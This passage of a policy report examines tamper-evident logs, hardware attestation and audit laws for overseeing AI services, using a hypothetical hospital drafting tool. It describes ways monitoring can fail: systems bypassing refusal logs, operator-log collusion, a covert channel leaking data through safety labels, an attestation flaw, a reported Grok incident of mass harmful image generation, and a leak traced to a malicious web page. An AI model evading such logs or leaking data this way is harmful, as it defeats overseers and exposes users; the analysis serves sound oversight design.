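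Operators such as hospitals are also harder to punish than certificate authorities. Chrome could reject a whole authority through a software update, and websites had more than a year to buy certificates elsewhere. Patients cannot switch hospitals so easily, and software should not shut a hospital down over a missing log entry. Certificate Transparency may be a better model for disciplining attestation providers than for disciplining the operators they serve. If a provider countersigned records that its own rules should have rejected, insurers and regulators could stop accepting its signatures, and its customers could move to a competitor.

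### Counting requests and refusals

One way to make omissions easier to recognise is to record each request before anyone knows how it will turn out. Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, proposes this for AI systems that refuse harmful requests. It is an individual Internet-Draft that expired in August 2026. The system would log an "ATTEMPT" before it starts any safety check. Later it would log exactly one outcome for that attempt: "DENY" for a refusal, "GENERATE" if it produced the content, or "ERROR" if it failed. A reader can then test whether

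attempts = refusals + generated items + errors

Suppose the hospital's drafting service followed this scheme and in one day logged 1,000 attempts, 962 drafts, 30 refusals and 5 errors, leaving three attempts with no outcome. The software might still be working on them, or somebody might have held back the results. An outcome with no attempt, or an attempt with two outcomes, would be more suspicious. The log doesn't check for these mismatches, so a monitor has to count the entries and match them.

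Because the attempt is logged first, the operator can't wait to see whether a request is embarrassing before deciding to log it. But Kamimura acknowledges that the scheme cannot detect a system that bypasses logging entirely. It also doesn't protect against collusion between the operator and whoever runs the log.

Kamimura's motivating case is a January 2026 incident with Grok, the AI system from Elon Musk's company xAI. By his account, Grok generated millions of harmful images while xAI claimed that its moderation was working, and outsiders could not check. A log of refusals would have shown that Grok refused some requests, but it could still have failed to refuse millions of others. Entries for generated images would have been more useful. Someone who found a harmful image online could have hashed it and searched the log for a match, which would have tied the image to Grok and shown that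 Grok had recorded no refusal. However, the output hash is optional in Kamimura's format, and a website that resizes or compresses an image changes its hash.

### Services that publish their software measurements

A log of software versions is much more like a log of certificates. The entries contain no patient data, and a user's phone can refuse to connect to a server whose software is not in the log, much as a browser rejects an unlogged certificate. Several large AI services now use hardware isolation and remote attestation in roughly this way.

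**Apple's Private Cloud Compute**, announced in June 2024, handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes a measurement of every production version of the server software in its own append-only log. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers with a logged measurement can read it. Apple also publishes the software, supplies tools for running it on a Mac, and offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. An outside observer monitors part of Apple's process for inspecting and registering its server hardware.

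Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish software after logging its measurement. During that time, outsiders can see that a new version exists but may not be able to examine it. A user harmed by a malicious version might therefore not learn of it for months, although Apple could not then deny having released it.

WhatsApp's Private Processing, which Meta described in April 2025, runs features such as message summaries. In Meta's design, the phone compares the server's measurement with a ledger held by a third party. This is stronger than a log kept by the operator alone, because Meta cannot give one group of users special software without leaving a record outside the company.

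The security firm Trail of Bits audited this system and found that it loaded some settings after the hardware had taken its measurement. An attacker inside Meta could have used those settings to insert malicious code without changing the measurement, so neither the phone nor the outside ledger would have detected the attack. Finding the flaw, which Meta has fixed, required expert review of the code.

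**Google's Private AI Compute**, announced in November 2025, also has the user's device check hardware evidence before it sends any data. NCC Group, another security firm, reviewed the system for Google and found that the timing of traffic through a relay meant to hide users' addresses could, under some conditions, help identify those users. Google considered the risk low because so many people use the service at once. NCC Group concluded that the design greatly limits the exposure of user data unless Google decides as an organisation to expose it. If an outside party held the list of permitted software, such a decision would at least be visible.

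Outsiders cannot buy much of the hardware behind such services. *OpenPcc* (2026) addresses this with an open-source design that runs on commercially available Intel and Nvidia processors and includes verifiable software logs. Its roots of trust can be verified separately, which should make it easier for a reader to see which party vouches for which component.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

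OpenAI's system has a different purpose, which is to detect misuse. OpenAI has agreed with many of its business customers not to keep their prompts or the model's answers, and this makes some misuse hard to spot. For example, an OpenAI representative said in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* that a planned cyberattack can look like a series of ordinary research questions. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes software that reviews related requests together without letting staff read them.

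The content stays on the customer's own servers, or on OpenAI's servers encrypted with keys that only the customer controls. If the software finds a problem, the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI receives its category and severity. The customer can then share the content, for example to appeal a decision.

OpenAI's August announcement mentions no public log, hardware attestation or outside checker. A customer with only that announcement would have to trust OpenAI that the software sends out only the two labels. OpenAI published a technical white paper in September. Citing it, Shiina and colleagues note that each review can disclose only a limited signal, but that the total disclosed over many reviews is still an open problem. If there were 64 possible combinations of category and severity, for example, each signal could carry 6 bits. A program designed to leak data could then send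 out 750 bytes, roughly a long paragraph, over 1,000 reviews. A customer-readable log of every signal would leave evidence of this but would not prevent it.

The stronger claims are about a companion product, Private Inference, which OpenAI began testing with a few business customers on 25 November 2026. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it keeps prompts and answers encrypted while isolated hardware processes them, and that outsiders can verify the security of that hardware. The value of this verification will depend on who publishes the expected measurements and whether anyone outside OpenAI has reviewed the software behind them. The Russian-language article *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) reported that the product was in closed alpha testing on 28 November, while the rollout of Private Safety Processing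 had begun in September.

These privacy measures could deprive the lawyer of a second record. Dai and colleagues' tests suggested that an AI supplier's stored copies of its customers' calls could serve as one, outside the operator's control. If the supplier keeps nothing, only the hospital would hold the readable evidence. Keeping data for a short time may not help either. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept business customers' data for 30 days if they used its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, but the lawyer asks in August about a note from June. A hash lodged with an attestation provider could fill part of this gap, because it takes up almost no space and reveals far less than the note.

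Frequent updates also create more work for outside reviewers. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on privacy-preserving infrastructure, lists software updates, incidents and appeals among the unsolved problems of this kind of system. A reviewer who takes a month to read one version will fall behind a company that releases a new one every week, and the log will fill with measurements that nobody outside the company has examined.

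### What each reader can find out

Some questions about the June note need only the log, while others need the hospital's cooperation or a court order.

| Question | Source of the answer |
|---|---|
| Did the log contain this entry by 10:30? | Published entries and witnessed checkpoints |
| Has anyone changed the entry since? | The same |
| Did the provider accept records from a retired version of the filter? | Published entries, if they include the software measurement |
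| Does the entry refer to this draft? | The hospital, which has to disclose the draft and any key |
| Did the measured program apply the filter to this text? | The hospital or provider, which has to disclose the hardware evidence and the code |
| Why was the filter off, and who knew? | Staff, emails and internal systems, usually under legal compulsion |

A public log mostly shows dates and changes. This helps in a dispute because it limits what the hospital can credibly claim, but the lawyer will usually need the hospital's files too.

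The operator can sometimes explain an incident without exposing the underlying data. In the café demonstration of CORDE, the user sent the operator a summary of the leak with the secret number blacked out. The operator instructed a second AI agent, running inside the protected hardware, to read the saved conversation. Shiina and colleagues report that the agent traced the leak to a malicious web page and left the secret out of its report. The ledger recorded that report before the operator received it. A hospital could investigate a wrong dose in a similar way without showing the whole consultation to its software supplier, although the finding would depend on an AI agent's reading of the evidence.

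Voluntary access lasts only as long as the operator allows it. OpenAI's outside assessors, for example, work in an environment that the company provides. An authority with legal powers can require access. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, 620 for other information about users, and 28 emergency requests.

A legal order can obtain only data that still exists and that the recipient can read. OpenAI states that its staff have no copy of the keys that customers control, so an order served on OpenAI should yield nothing readable from storage encrypted with those keys. The lawyer would have to send the demand to the hospital. The law can also require a supplier to keep some data it would otherwise delete. The Next Web reports that OpenAI retains images flagged as apparent child sexual abuse material for review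 and reporting, even for customers with zero data retention.

### What the entries give away

Certificate logs attracted readers their designers did not have in mind. For *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem*, Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues (2018) created hard-to-guess web addresses and revealed them only through certificates in the logs. Outsiders started probing the addresses within minutes. A company that names a server after an unannounced product can also reveal the product by ordering a certificate for that server. Some certificate authorities wanted to hide parts of the names in log entries, but the major browsers did not accept this.

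The hospital's entries would contain no words from any note, yet they could reveal a good deal:

- **Volume.** If a clinic's entries fall from 400 a day to 250, its competitors can see that it has lost patients or that its system is failing.
- **Timing.** An entry at 3 a.m. from a small psychiatric clinic probably concerns an emergency, and a neighbour may know who went there that night.
- **Client names.** A list of hospitals in the log is also the provider's customer list, which a rival could use to find sales leads.

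Kamimura warns that a session number can link several requests from the same person, and that the model name reveals which systems an organisation uses. His format also requires a plain hash of each prompt, which lets an attacker guess a prompt and check it against the hash. He suggests limiting who can search the entries and how often, and deleting entries after a time. But he also suggests keeping entries for at least two years in regulated settings and five where the stakes are highest, which gives an attacker plenty of time to guess. Keyed commitments would be a better defence.

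The provider could publish one hash for each hour's records. This would hide the number of entries and their exact times, and a patient could still prove that a particular note was in the batch. But monitors could no longer count the entries and compare the total with the AI supplier's bill. Padding each batch with dummy records has the same drawback. No technical setting will satisfy both the hospital and the monitors, because the figures that would embarrass the hospital are often the ones monitors need.

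The other option is a restricted log, such as CORDE, where each user can read every record about their own data and nobody else's. Shiina and colleagues point out that users don't need a common view of all the records, which lets an operator split the ledger among customers as the service grows. This suits a person who wants to know where their own data went, but not a researcher who wants to know whether the same filter failed at 12 hospitals, because no single user can see the pattern.

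For clinical notes, the most workable compromise is probably to publish the checkpoints and software measurements but restrict access to individual records. Witnesses could still detect if anyone altered past log entries. Patients could check their own notes, and the health regulator and a few approved researchers could read everything, with the hospitals' names removed where possible.

Requiring readers to apply for access would protect patients, but it would also let somebody choose the readers. Ayer didn't need permission to search for Symantec's mistakes, and Symantec would have been very unlikely to choose him. If the hospital or the provider approves applications, it can turn away the people most likely to find something. An outside body should therefore make those decisions under published criteria, and publish the number of applications it refuses and its reasons.

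## What law requires of independent attestation

An outside body can choose the hospital's attestation provider or the readers of its log only if someone gives that body the authority. Lawmakers have begun to write rules for outside checks on AI. How far each rule goes depends on whether it requires the checker to be independent, how it defines independence, and whether it requires anyone to publish the result in a form that would expose later tampering.

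As of December 2026, none of the AI rules below required a published, tamper-evident log. Of the rules covered here, only a European regulation on electronic ledgers deals with tamper-evident records in any detail, and it was not written for AI.

| Rule | Independent checker? | Test of independence | Tamper-evident publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | For some systems | No part in designing, selling or using the system; no consulting | No |
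| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Usually, for the riskiest models | External to the developer | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly from 2028 | No financial interest in either direction; fee unrelated to findings | No, only a redacted report on the developer's website |
| California AB 1405 | Yes, for audits of compliance with state law | No conflicting interests; no auditing of one's own work | No, the report goes to the client |
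| California SB 813 | No duty to hire one | No operational or management dependence; fee unrelated to findings | No |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Yes | None | No |
| EU qualified electronic ledgers | A supervised company runs the ledger | No rule against serving an affiliate | Tamper-evident, but not necessarily public |

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants. The maker of such a system (the act calls it the "provider") has to complete a conformity assessment before selling the system. For most of the uses that the act lists, the maker does the assessment itself.

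Assessment by a *notified body*, a testing organisation designated by a national authority, is compulsory in two main cases. The first is when the maker of a biometric system has not fully applied the official technical standards. The second is when a product's own safety law already calls for a notified body, as it does for many medical devices. Notified bodies must be independent of the maker and its competitors and may not sell consulting that conflicts with their work, though the maker usually chooses and pays them.

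High-risk systems must also record events automatically. The maker and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control, normally for at least six months. Authorities can demand to see the logs, but the act does not require anyone to give an outsider a copy or even a hash of them. The hospital can therefore keep its records only in its own database, and a patient who sued after a year might find that it had lawfully deleted them.

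The hospital's drafting service may not count as high-risk. The act's list doesn't mention clinical notes, and software that only writes them is not always a medical device.

The EU's "Omnibus" amendments also give makers of high-risk systems more time to comply. They took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

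Developers of the most capable general-purpose models fall under different rules, and can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test these models unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed the code's process, or they searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days.

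Koivula and Tlaie write that the EU's code requires independent assessments in some situations, while NPR reports that the EU only recommends them. Both accounts can be correct because signing the code is voluntary, but a company that signs it takes on the commitment.

### Illinois requires an audit but no log

On 6 July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). California and New York already had safety laws for large AI developers, but Illinois was the first state to require a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audit requirement applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. The act does not cover organizations that don't train models, such as a hospital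 that only uses them.

From 2028, each company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an auditor to check that it has met this duty and related ones. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The auditor also examines the company's internal controls, but does not have to test the model. A company could therefore pass the audit by following a weak framework.

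The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. These rules still let the developer choose a different auditor the next year. The possibility of being replaced put pressure on the hospital's provider when it began refusing records.

The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but the developer may make the auditor read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. An auditor who leaves without copies will struggle to show later that the developer altered a document. Listing a hash of each document in the report would solve this without revealing much, but the act does not require it.

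Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must post a summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If the developer later replaced the redacted copy on its website, a comparison with the state's copy would reveal the change. But the developer keeps the unredacted report, and nobody has to publish a hash of it.

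So Illinois law requires an independent audit and a public report, but no transparency log.

The act also protects whistleblowers, but only certain safety employees who report serious dangers or violations to state or federal authorities, or to people with authority inside the company. It does not cover reports to the outside auditor. An employee in the position that Korbak described at OpenAI, accused of telling an outside evaluator too much, would have to seek protection under other laws.

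### California's register and its designated verifiers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. From 2029, the first (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) bars anyone from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without joining a state register. A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. It is unclear whether an attestation provider's work would count. It might if state law required the hospital's filter and the hospital used the provider's signatures to show that it had complied.

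The independence rules are more detailed than those in Illinois:

- An auditor must turn down work if a financial, business or employment tie would be likely to impair its judgement. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as such a tie.
- It may not audit a control that it designed, built or operated for the client. A company that sold the hospital its filter could not then conduct a covered audit of that filter.
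- People who had substantial responsibility for the subject of the audit while working for the client have to wait 12 months before they can audit it.
- Nobody may look for a job with the client while taking part in the audit.

An earlier version of the bill would have banned auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit. Lawmakers dropped the ban, so an auditor can start negotiating for a job with the client as soon as the audit ends.

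The audit report must disclose any important evidence that the auditor could not get. That disclosure would be useful to the lawyer, but the report goes to the client and the state does not publish it. The public register lists auditors and their methods, but not their audit results. The auditor must keep its reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, so a court might still obtain them.

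The second law creates a category of *independent verification organisations*, or IVOs. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating auditors as IVOs. An IVO's operations and management must be independent of the company it assesses, but it may accept payment from that company at market rates. It must report each year on its methods and any changes to its funding.

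No company has to hire an IVO. If a company hires one and someone later sues over harm from its AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The hospital could show such an audit to a jury, and the opposing lawyer could reply that the audit did not cover the draft with the wrong dose.

### The White House Accord and the bills in Congress

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The companies committed to internal controls, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White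 House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) describes the outside auditor as "independent" but doesn't define the term.

The accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet to write the standards themselves. None of the four commitments requires them to publish what an auditor finds, so a critical report could go no further than a company's board.

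Several federal proposals would go further:

- **The Great American AI Act**, a discussion draft from June, would require audits of the leading developers twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Such a freeze might stop the Illinois audits before they begin.
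- **The FRONTIER Act**, described in Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, would also require independent audits. OpenAI supports it, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports.
- **Anthropic's draft bill** would have evaluators register with the Commerce Department and report certain imminent dangers within 72 hours. It would override some state laws on outside evaluation, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).
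- **The American AI Security Act**, introduced on 10 November, would have the National Security Agency review powerful models for up to 60 days before release. Its sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, argues that private testers lack the staff and security clearances to replace the government, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but on 1 December *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described the direction of AI legislation as still unclear. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by early January. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for rules on frontier models, but warns that divided government makes the outcome uncertain.

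### The dispute over licensed verifiers

The idea behind California's IVOs comes largely from Fathom, a nonprofit that has promoted it for two years. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the bill's source. In Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the model has three parts:

1. The government decides which outcomes count as safe enough.
2. Private organisations, licensed by the government, compete to verify whether AI systems achieve those outcomes.
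3. Developers choose whether to take part. Those that pass get a mark that customers can trust and more certainty about their legal position.

The draft Great American AI Act would use licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) to oversee frontier models. An IVO that found an imminent threat would notify attorneys general, who could ask a court to intervene. Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May 2026, and Virginia ordered a study.

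SB 813 enacts only part of the model. An earlier draft would have created a commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law sets criteria for the verifiers but no safety outcomes for AI systems, and it offers developers no immunity from lawsuits.

*Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, an opinion article by the policy analyst Keller Scholl, argues that the market at the centre of the model would defeat its purpose, because developers choose who verifies them and a verifier therefore earns more by being fast and cheap than by being strict. Scholl points to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The government had certified them too, but a bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. An agency that refused to give way would have lost business at once,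 while any penalty for bad ratings was years away and too small to threaten its survival.

Customers might not correct this, because much of the harm from an AI system could fall on people who never bought it. The buyer of a building, by contrast, wants strict fire inspections because they could lose the building. Scholl also doubts the remedy of assigning verifiers at random, arguing that it would remove the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve their methods.

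Fathom's article does not mention Scholl, but it offers some answers. Under its proposal, the government would set the outcomes, so verifiers could not compete by lowering the standard. Licensed verifiers would have to follow rules on conflicts of interest and financial independence. Fathom criticises an OpenAI proposal for letting developers hire their own auditors without those protections. It also wants verification to be compulsory for catastrophic risks, and accepts that a competitive market suits the voluntary tier better.

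The first answer is weak because whoever takes the measurement can be lenient without changing the standard, as happened in Gujarat. Fathom's concession on compulsory verification is more persuasive, although it leaves open who would choose the verifier.

Scholl's point about random assignment is also too strong. The Gujarat reform combined random assignment with pay for accuracy, so auditors could still gain by doing better work. A regulator could likewise assign more hospitals to the attestation providers that caught the most records with deliberate defects. This would be harder to do with verifiers of frontier models, because there is no agreed way to measure whether a model is safe.

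### A supervised ledger with a legal effect

The EU has a legal category that would fit the company running the hospital's log. Its eIDAS regulation governs electronic signatures, timestamps and similar "trust services". A 2024 revision added *electronic ledgers*, defined as sequences of records that ensure the records' integrity and the accuracy of their chronological order.

A *qualified* ledger has to meet four further conditions:

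- One or more qualified trust service providers, which are companies under government supervision, create and manage it.
- It establishes where each record came from.
- It puts the records in a single chronological sequence.
- Any later change to the data is immediately detectable.

EU courts must presume that the records in a qualified electronic ledger are intact and in the right order. A lawyer relying on such a ledger would not have to explain to a judge how Merkle trees work. If a hospital claimed that someone had changed an entry, it would have to produce evidence. Courts cannot reject an ordinary ledger as evidence merely because it is electronic or unqualified, but they don't have to presume anything in its favour.

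The presumption covers only integrity and order, so the lawyer could still argue that the record was false from the start.

Supervision is the part most worth copying. A qualified company must pay for an outside audit at least every two years. The national supervisor can order further audits or withdraw the company's qualified status. The company must also keep a plan for closing down and preserve relevant records afterwards, which addresses provider insolvency. Each country publishes a signed list of its qualified companies and their past status, so the lawyer could check whether the ledger's operator was qualified in June.

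The regulation doesn't require witnesses, so even a supervised operator could still present a split view if it were dishonest. DigiNotar shows the limits of supervision. It issued qualified certificates under the supervision of a Dutch regulator, which ended its registration only after the fraud had become public.

The regulation also doesn't bar a company from running a ledger for its own parent or affiliates. For the hospital, a regulator could combine qualified status with a ban on common ownership and a minimum number of outside witnesses.

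### Who checks the provider, and who pays for a mistake

*Accreditation* means that an authoritative body has examined a checker's competence and independence. Each EU country has one national accreditation body, which may not compete with the organisations it accredits. Koivula and Tlaie want a formal accreditation scheme for AI assessors, based on published standards for methods and evidence. Nobody appears to run such a scheme for attestation providers.

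Powers to remove a bad checker vary widely:

| Checker | Who can remove it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU notified body | The national authority that designated it | Restriction, suspension or loss of its designation |
| Illinois auditor | Nobody, under the act | The developer can hire someone else |
| Registered auditor in California | The state agency, after notice and a chance to fix the problem or object | Removal from the register and possible referral to the attorney general |
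| IVO in California | The state agency, under procedures due by 2028 | Suspension or loss of its designation |
| Auditor under the White House Accord | Only the company that hired it | Loss of the client |
| Operator of an EU qualified ledger | The national supervisor | Loss of qualified status |

For licensed accountants in California, the accountancy board investigates instead. An authority that removes an attestation provider should also state which of the provider's signatures are in doubt. Otherwise, one hospital's complaint could discredit every honest record the provider signed for other hospitals.

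Suppose the provider countersigned the record for the wrong dose without the hardware evidence its own rules required. The patient would normally sue the hospital first. The hospital might then claim against the provider under their contract, but technology contracts often limit damages to the fees paid. The patient has no contract with the provider, and courts differ on whether someone without a contract can recover money for a carelessly issued certificate.

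The nearest precedent comes from medical devices. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, certified its quality system. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, but had to act on signs that a device might break the rules. The court left compensation to national law. The German patient who brought the case lost, but French courts later found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

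Illinois fines the developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The act has no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report, and it gives injured people no new right to sue. Careless auditors elsewhere may not face large fines either. Scholl notes that accountants for FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, faced a fine of just $745,000.

EU rules are more demanding. Notified bodies under the AI Act must carry liability insurance unless their government takes on the risk. Under eIDAS, a trust service provider is liable for damage it causes by intentionally or negligently breaking the regulation. The court presumes a qualified provider was at fault unless the provider proves otherwise. Any provider can limit its liability by telling customers beforehand how far they may rely on the service, provided third parties can also recognise the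 limits.

An attestation provider could use the same approach by stating in every entry what its countersignature does and does not vouch for. This would be fair to the insurer and the patient, who could see what they were relying on. It would also leave the patient with no claim against the provider if the hospital's record passed every check but was false.
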